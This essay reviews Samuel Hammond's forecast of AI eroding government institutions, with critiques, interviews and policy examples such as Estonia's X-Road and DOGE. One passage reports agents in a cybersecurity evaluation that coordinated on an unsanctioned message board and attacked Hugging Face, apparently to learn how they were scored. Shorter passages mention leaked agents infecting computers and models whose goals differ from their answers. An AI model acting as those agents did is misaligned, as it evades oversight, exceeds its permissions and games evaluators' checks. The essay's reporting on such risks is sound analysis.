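In the forecast's first period, AI makes content so cheap to produce that most of what appears online is synthetic. Copyright starts to fail, and news organisations and Hollywood turn against AI. Companies automate paperwork, with an economic effect like the downsizing of the late 1990s. Several "weakly agentic" AIs, which can act for themselves to a limited degree, leak onto the internet and infect computers, much as the Morris worm did in 1988. The open internet then breaks up. Platforms demand proof that users are human, people move their conversations to encrypted channels, and governments rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications.

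This period still has a year to run. Music offers one test of the claim about synthetic content. Deezer (October 2026), a streaming service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. But these tracks made up only 1 to 3 percent of streams, so AI had changed what people upload to the service far more than what they listen to. Up to 85 percent of the tracks' streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

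The closest match to the leaked agents came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the evaluators scored them. Hammond had foreseen agents getting out of control, though he pictured malware loose on the internet rather than agents in a company's own test. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

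Criminals are also using AI agents. From September, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in attacks using them, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026). The centre said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled (HRD America, December 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). This is consistent with Hammond's forecast, since he expects heavy job losses only after 2028 and unemployment was also low during the downsizing of the late 1990s.

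### 2028 to 2039: agencies and courts fall behind

In the second period, from 2028 to 2031, AGI becomes possible. Hammond takes his date of 2029 from Epoch AI, a research group that estimated when there would be enough computing power to imitate human performance by brute force. In the interview, he said Epoch's estimate had 2029 as the most likely year but a median of about 2036, so Part III uses the earlier date.

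Once such models are cheap to run, they can watch an employee work and then take over without companies having to redesign anything first. Knowledge work divides between a few highly paid people who direct teams of AIs and many others who depend on patronage, fame or closely monitored jobs. Hammond cites the legal profession as a precedent. In the early 1990s, American lawyers' incomes clustered around $60,000. After online legal research arrived, a second cluster formed at the big firms, with much higher incomes.

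Hammond argues that a team of AIs can replace many separate specialists, so people trade less with distant strangers and need common laws less. In his forecast, AI lobbyists and robotic callers with local accents swamp Congress with messages, and it eventually passes reforms that are too modest.

The agencies created by the New Deal and the Great Society begin to break down between 2032 and 2035. Three people with a team of AIs can build a company worth billions, and regulators cannot keep up. New drug applications pile up at the Food and Drug Administration, so patients turn to grey markets. Tax revenue falls because income moves from wages to capital, and AI accountants arrange it in partnerships too complicated to audit. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and commercial disputes move to private arbitration, where an AI judge can read all the evidence and rule in an afternoon.

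Hammond compares the pressure on agencies to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by sending it more requests than it can answer. He made the same argument about courts and regulators to Forethought, a research organisation, in February 2026. The extra load need not be huge. If a court can close 1,100 cases a year and new filings rise from 1,000 to 1,500, its backlog grows by 400 cases a year. But the backlog stops growing if the court uses AI to close 1,500 cases a year, or if higher fees discourage enough filings. Hammond has to assume that courts will do neither for years while litigants automate freely. Private arbitration also depends on public courts, because a loser who refuses to pay usually keeps refusing until a court orders payment.

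Between 2036 and 2039, general-purpose robots disrupt manual work in the same way. New services had already pushed economic growth above 5 percent, and now the production of goods grows rapidly too. But local services that still rely on people become very expensive because teachers and police officers could earn more elsewhere, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Some local governments automate and others decline. Families leave public schools for AI tutors, and neighbourhoods buy their own drones. The federal government hands more of its administration to companies such as Amazon and Palantir, until it is little more than a collection of contracts.

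### The 2040s: company towns and Solano County

By the 2040s, people can train powerful models on ordinary computers, and the government's licensing of AI breaks down. Telecommunications companies restrict AI instead, by refusing to carry traffic from unapproved systems. Many cities turn themselves into company towns. Investors pay for security and recover the money through land rents, since people will pay more to live somewhere safe. Checkpoints scan arriving cars, and sensors test the sewage for engineered germs. Militias and drug cartels threaten those who stay outside.

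In Hammond's forecast, countries fall into three types: police states or Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, and open societies with strong digital governments like Estonia's. Strong states conquer failed neighbours. The United States would be a failed state if not for its scattered enclaves, and its army is busy with threats at home.

The story ends just before 2045 in Solano County, California. Two weeks before Part III came out, the press revealed that Silicon Valley investors were behind a company buying farmland there for a new city. Hammond imagines it as a free city of rich AI engineers, who have just trained a system with billions of times the computing power of all human brains combined. They know that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, could be catastrophic, but out of pride and curiosity they want to switch it on anyway, and Hammond implies that no one will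 stop them.

Hammond told Docker that this part was a little tongue in cheek, but it contains his main argument about existential risk, which is that the order of AI risks matters. Suppose a reckless launch would end in disaster one time in five, and a capable government would prevent nine launches in ten. Each attempted launch then carries a 2 percent risk of disaster. If no government can intervene, the same technology carries a 20 percent risk. Earlier AI systems could therefore make superintelligence more dangerous without directly harming anyone, by weakening the institutions that might have controlled it.

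### Whether alignment gets easier

Hammond's forecast that institutions will wear away slowly assumes that AI does not cause a catastrophe by itself first. In the forecast, alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, gets easier as models grow. He said in the interview that he was partly exploring what could go wrong even if alignment was easy, but he also thinks easy alignment is likely. Language models are sensitive to context and human values, so he does not expect them to follow an instruction to an absurd extreme. Neural networks trained separately often develop similar internal representations, some of which resemble those in the brain, so large models may be less alien than people fear. He also thought researchers were making good progress in interpreting the models.

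Docker objected that a model can give the right answers without having learned the right goals, and might act differently in situations unlike those in its training. Hammond agreed, and compared training by human feedback to the evolution of dogs, which look guilty because people reward the look, whether or not they feel anything. He also accepted that his reasoning might fail for a superintelligence, so he meant it to cover only the years before Solano County.

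Recent evidence gives him limited support even there. The AI company Anthropic had stated that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (October 2026) gave its best guess that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

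If current models are safe because their capabilities are limited, larger models will lose that protection. METR's review does not show that alignment gets harder with scale, but Hammond's forecast depends on models staying safe after they become capable. If they don't, AI could directly cause a disaster while governments still function, and the slow decay of institutions would matter less.

### The years between AGI and superintelligence

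Hammond's sequence would also take years. He expects AGI in about 2029 and superintelligence in about 2045, and he places nearly all the decay of American government between the two.

As of the end of 2026, Hammond's date for AGI looks reasonable. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026). Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, uses a stricter standard, the full range of human cognitive abilities, and expects AI to meet it within two to three years (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026).

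Neither forecast is about superintelligence, so neither shows how long after AGI it would arrive. Hammond expects a long gap because he thinks shortages of data and computing power will hold back the largest models. The opposing view is that AGI would speed up AI research, since a system that can do most cognitive work can also help design its successor.

If superintelligence followed a 2029 AGI by three years, it would arrive in 2032. On Hammond's timeline, federal agencies would only be beginning to break down by then, and the federal government would already require safety evaluations of the most powerful models. The government could therefore still stop the engineers in Solano County, if officials understood in time what was about to be switched on.

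## Hammond's remedy and how the series was received

Hammond's answer to the Solano County problem is a constrained Leviathan, a government quick enough to understand such a project and strong enough to stop it, but still subject to law. In the Cognitive Revolution interview he defined the term as limited government, but he thinks modern liberty depends on a strong state.

The series has no Part IV, so readers have to piece Hammond's proposal together from the end of Part II and his later work. In Part II, he argues that, at a minimum, governments must use AI in their own work, give up functions that AI makes obsolete, and arrive at a new social contract, which he hopes will be "far more Swiss than Pashtun". He has since said a good deal about the first two, but little about what the contract would contain.

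### AI inside the government

Hammond compares the task to the Red Queen's race in Lewis Carroll, where Alice has to run just to stay in place. An agency can work as well as it did last year and still fall behind if the companies it regulates now have AI lawyers.

One of Hammond's examples is Congress, where, he told the Center for Humane Technology in 2025, members often have only a day or two to read a bill of more than a thousand pages. They could use a language model to learn what the bill does for their state and to find clauses that might serve a hidden purpose. He said most congressional offices he talks to already use ChatGPT regularly, against their own guidelines.

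Hammond would let officials experiment before anyone writes detailed rules, much as a university might see where students walk across a lawn before laying paths. But he also warns against buying big systems too early, because a government can get stuck with something inferior. He wants the government to follow closely behind private companies. This is consistent with the Red Queen's race, in which the government only has to keep the gap from growing.

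In *Ninety-five theses on AI*, a list that a blog reposted in March 2025, Hammond calls for "firmware-level" reforms to the civil service, procurement, administrative procedure and the structure of agencies, because better software alone will not be enough. For example, even if a computer model could one day predict a drug's effects reliably, the Food and Drug Administration would still need human trials because the law requires them. How fast the agency can adapt therefore depends on Congress, which Hammond thinks would have to legislate at a pace not seen since Franklin Roosevelt.

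Bullock and colleagues give a smaller example in the 2025 paper that Hammond co-wrote. A tax department tested a model that identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the department then acted late or inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up.

Hammond expects the hardest fights to be over obsolete government functions. If every car drives itself and nobody dies on the roads, he asks, will the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wither away or turn into something else? The case is less clear than he suggests, because self-driving cars have already given the agency new work investigating their software, and a low death rate might partly be a result of that work.

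He would also repeal many existing rules in fields like health care, finance and education, while setting stricter safety standards for the companies that build the most powerful AI. He argues that these existing rules will slow the adoption of AI much more than laws about AI will. But many of them protect people from harms that have nothing to do with AI, and he has not said how to tell which ones are no longer needed.

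### Estonia's X-Road

In Part III, Hammond gives Estonia as his example of a free and orderly state. He returned to it in his February 2026 interview with Forethought, which describes the model as "government-as-API". An API is an interface that lets one program request data or a service from another.

Estonia's main interface is X-Road, which it launched in 2001. Suppose a parent logs in with a state-issued digital identity and a PIN to apply for a benefit, and the benefits office needs to confirm the family's address. The office's software passes a request to the office's security server, a gateway that signs and encrypts the request and sends it over the internet to the population register's gateway. That gateway verifies the signature and checks whether the register allows this office to make this kind of query. If so, the register looks up the address and returns it, signed and encrypted,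 by the same route. Both gateways keep time-stamped records, so neither side can later deny the exchange.

Each agency keeps its own records, so no central database holds everything. The operator of X-Road maintains the list of members and gateways but does not handle the data they exchange. Estonians can also check online which agencies have looked at their records in many of the main registers.

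This partly shows how Hammond's constrained state could work in practice, because officials can work quickly but leave a trail. However, X-Road enforces only the permissions it is given. A government could change the rules to let its police query every register through the same connections. The system makes abuse easier to detect, but courts and voters still have to punish it. Sharing one form of identity also concentrates risk. In 2017 a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian identity cards forced the government to suspend their certificates until people updated them.

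HKS Student Policy Review's *Government as a Platform* calls Estonia the clearest current example of a government that offers shared databases and applications for others to build on. The United States would find it harder to do the same. Estonia has only about 1.3 million people, and it rebuilt its institutions after leaving the Soviet Union. Statecraft's *How to Digitize the Government* describes how aggressively it remade its economy at the same time. The United States has many more old systems to connect and no national identity system, a gap Hammond lists among the obstacles.

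Estonia's digital government also depends on more than technology. An Estonian perspective in the Tony Blair Institute's *AI Won't Transform Government Without Governable Data* distinguishes putting existing services online from changing how government works, and stresses legal clarity and accountability as well as data. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* ranks Estonia among the consistently high performers in government AI between 2023 and 2025. It has no 2025 score for the United States, which did not take part in the survey.

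### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

A capable government would also need to know what the most powerful models can do. In a 2023 article for Politico, Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. On The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he described it as a joint venture between the government and the leading AI companies, which would keep their commercial products but move their riskiest research into secure data centres. The project would use risk levels similar to those for biology laboratories.

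Companies could then share safety research without breaking antitrust law. Researchers could also run AI's equivalent of gain-of-function experiments, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. For example, they might train a model to deceive people and see how it behaves.

Hammond noted that the original Manhattan Project cost $26 billion in today's money, and argued that only governments could afford to build enormous systems just to see what would result. That argument looks much weaker now, since the largest American technology companies together spent more than $300 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it for AI. The case for government involvement now depends more on security and oversight than on money.

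By 2025 Hammond opposed a secret federal data centre that would build advanced AI. He said it would be dangerous and slower than leaving the work to companies, and stressed that his proposal had been about safety. But the 2023 version included government-funded training of very large models, so it separated safety research from building AI less than he now suggests.

### Despotism from inside the agencies

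Hammond's paper with Justin Bullock, a scholar of public administration, and Seb Krier, who works on AI policy, gives the fullest account of the remedy. The two dangers it describes, the "despotic" and the "absent" Leviathan, match those in the essays. It adds a discussion of how AI could change a government from within, through individual decisions, the structure of agencies and democratic feedback.

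Agencies mostly use AI to sort data and advise officials, but Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to produce "artificial bureaucrats" that can also exercise judgement. This could make some decisions fairer. For example, the US tax authority audits many low-income workers who claim a particular tax credit, partly because crude software can easily check their simple returns, and Black single mothers bear much of the burden. Better AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich. The danger is that officials would merely approve what machines recommend, for instance because they had only a minute to review each case.

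AGI could also replace an agency's hierarchy of offices with a single system. Politicians could then more easily get their instructions carried out, which would reduce the principal-agent problem that kept the early American state small. But staff who disobey can also be a safeguard, and an order that once took thousands of officials to carry out might need only a handful of people who control the system.

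Bullock and colleagues discuss getting democratic feedback from "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could express their views on far more questions than people have time to consider. They suggest that a twin that represented someone correctly 99 percent of the time might be a reasonable proxy. Across millions of twins, the mistakes in the other 1 percent of cases would mostly cancel out if they were independent, but twins built on the same model could all make the same mistake and swing a close vote.

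Hammond and his co-authors recommend privacy technology that can analyse encrypted data without revealing it, AI whose reasoning people can inspect, and agencies in which humans keep real oversight. They also want governments to rehearse possible futures and try out new institutions on a small scale. One model is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X. It favours notes that people with opposing political views agree are helpful, and anyone can inspect its algorithm.

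Hammond's essays present AI in government mainly as a cure for state weakness, and the paper corrects this imbalance by also treating it as a route to despotism. But the paper's recommendations are mostly aims, with no rule for what to do when they conflict. In his theses, Hammond warns against slowing the public sector's use of AI with extra layers of process and oversight. Meaningful human oversight is such a layer, and the paper does not specify how much delay it is worth.

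### DOGE

DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was a practical test of that conflict. The Trump administration set it up in January 2025 to overhaul federal agencies, with Elon Musk as its public face. Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, recalled that Hammond had been very optimistic about it beforehand and asked him how it had gone.

In the June 2025 interview, Hammond called DOGE a "huge mixed bag". He still thought that staying in the corridor would take something like it, free of the political constraints that block large reforms. By his account, DOGE's job was to use information technology to restore presidential control of the bureaucracy, and it attacked the US foreign aid agency first because the president had ordered a pause in foreign aid.

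He also saw useful work that got less attention. A friend of his had become chief information officer at the Department of Health and Human Services, where staff could not share files because offices used different file systems. X-Road solves this kind of problem, and Hammond thinks agencies must fix it before they can use AI agents on a large scale.

His defence of DOGE exposes a difficulty with the constrained Leviathan, because the freedom from constraint that attracted him also made DOGE dangerous. A small team with access to many agencies' systems and a mandate from the president can repair file-sharing, but it can also shut down programmes before Congress or the courts respond. DOGE was also short-lived, and in November 2025 the head of the federal personnel office told Reuters that it no longer existed as a centralised body.

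### Perfect enforcement and the Emirates

Even a well-meaning government could become oppressive by enforcing laws too well. Bullock and colleagues use the example of Tesla, which had to recall its driver-assistance software in 2022 because cars were rolling through stop signs. Human drivers do this all the time, and police usually let it pass when the road is empty. They attribute the behavior to training on human driving, but Tesla had programmed it as a feature. The example still supports their point, because a regulator ended the practice in nearly 54,000 cars with one software update.

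Lawmakers often set penalties assuming that most offenders won't be caught. Suppose a driver rolls through 100 stop signs a year, the fine is $150 and police catch one offence in 200. The driver pays $75 a year on average. If a camera caught every offence, the driver would pay $15,000 a year, and the fine would have to fall to 75 cents to keep the total at $75.

Hammond argued in the Forethought interview that perfect enforcement of existing laws would be effectively totalitarian. The paper is a little more hopeful, since automated enforcement would expose bad laws and create pressure to change them. But changing them would add to the work of Congress, which Hammond already considers too slow.

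Hammond also discussed the United Arab Emirates as a preview of government after scarcity. He had made the comparison with Gulf monarchies in 2023, which can pump oil, import as much labour as they want and build huge projects in the desert. If AI and robots did most of the work, other governments might be similarly wealthy.

The host, Fin Moorhouse, suggested that life might be very different for guest workers. Hammond replied that the UAE treated them better than some of its neighbours did. He described the country as very westernised and said it was fighting proxy wars in Africa on behalf of a more secular and liberal form of Islam.

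One reader objected in a published reply that the UAE was probably supporting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group in Sudan's civil war. The group killed about 60,000 residents of El Fasher, according to some estimates from satellite images. The reader thought this made the UAE a much bleaker model of the future. The UAE denies arming the group, though a United Nations panel found the allegations credible in 2024.

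The objection matters for Hammond's theory as well as for his view of the UAE. Governments that depend on taxes need their citizens to work and cooperate, which gives citizens some power to demand rights. A government funded by oil has less reason to bargain, and machines could provide the same kind of income. Robots would spare guest workers the hardship but would not restore citizens' bargaining power.

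### Interviews and borrowed ideas

Hammond's series seems to have spread mainly through conversation. In autumn 2023 he discussed it with the Future of Life Institute and with Macro Musings, an economics podcast whose host, David Beckworth, works at the Mercatus Center. TechFreedom devoted an episode to the essays in 2024. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, produced an audio edition. Hammond also discussed related topics with the Intercollegiate Studies Institute, a conservative student organisation, in *Samuel Hammond on Artificial Intelligence, Techno-Leviathan, and Human Nature*.

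The series has an unusually broad audience for an argument about AI, including libertarians, conservatives and people worried about catastrophic risk. Raskin told Hammond that Tristan Harris, Raskin's co-founder, had borrowed a little from one of Hammond's talks for a TED talk about a "narrow path" for AI. Raskin thought Hammond had in turn borrowed some points about surveillance from a talk by him and Harris.

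Written criticism of the series is much harder to find, so the most useful objections come from interviewers. Daniel Barcay, Raskin's co-host, challenged Hammond's habit of calling technological change a "package deal", in which the benefits and the disruption come together. He worried that the phrase leaves out people's power to make a transition go better or worse.

Hammond answered that a good surfer still has to wait for a wave. People can make choices that matter greatly at certain moments, but they can't choose each part of the result separately. He recalled an interview in which Kevin Roberts, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, welcomed the 10 percent economic growth that superintelligence might bring but did not want humanity to become something else. Roberts might have to accept both the growth and the change in humanity, or give up both.

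Barcay accepted that technology changes society and asked how much of the outcome remains open, so this reply misses his question. Industrial technology supported both Sweden's welfare state and Stalin's Soviet Union, so it evidently left a lot to choose. Hammond concedes elsewhere in the conversation that building one all-powerful superintelligence is a choice, and that the few companies and countries able to do it could in theory agree not to.

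Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a broader criticism in *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay about predictions that AI will transform social institutions. They think such writing is more likely to mislead clever people than to guide public action, and they trace it to myths at least twenty years older than language models. Part of this fits Hammond, who read Kurzweil as a boy and ends his forecast close to Kurzweil's date for the singularity. But the origins of his argument about monitoring costs do not make it wrong, and it has independent support from economic history.

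### Concentrated power and sturdy institutions

Dean Ball, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), comes close to Hammond's position. Ball sees the state as a tragic necessity and thinks AI might one day perform enough of its core functions to make new kinds of civilisation possible. According to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*, this idea intrigues him as a classical liberal but frightens him as a conservative.

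Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, worries that AI could concentrate power rather than fragment it. She thinks a small group could gain extreme power without a coup, while elections continued but mattered less and less. Checks and balances developed over centuries among people working at human speed, so a leader or company with a vast AI workforce might get around them.

The disagreement depends on who can put AI to work. Hammond expects powerful agents to spread widely and overwhelm the state. But equal access to a model does not give people equal power. If a citizen can afford to run ten copies and a company can run ten million, the company gains far more. Hammond describes some of this inequality in Part III, where the owners of the strongest AI companies become a power elite and the gap between open and private models widens. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism,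 Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), Tyler Cowen and Daron Acemoglu discussed the related question of whether open-source models weaken the worry about centralisation.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that liberal societies are so fragile. They criticise longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, for describing the path to a good outcome as so narrow that small errors could be permanent. Liberal societies have survived similar predictions of crisis. Goldstein and Salib ask whether each of the standard arguments for markets and democracy would still hold with transformative AI, space settlement and explosive growth. They conclude that most would and several would get stronger.

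Hammond's own paper partly supports them. Industrialisation made it easier for workers to organise against governments, and democracies adapted with social security and collective bargaining. But those reforms took decades, and several European democracies collapsed in the meantime.

In *Liberalism Forever*, a Forethought interview about their paper, Goldstein and Salib's "null hypothesis" is that today's institutions may already hold most of the answers. Hammond uses the same phrase in Part III for his assumption that AI will be at least as destabilising as the printing press, so each side puts the burden of proof on the other. Goldstein and Salib also prefer improving institutions step by step to designing a final state. This is close to Hammond's experimental approach to government, but it works only if institutions can learn from one change before the next arrives.
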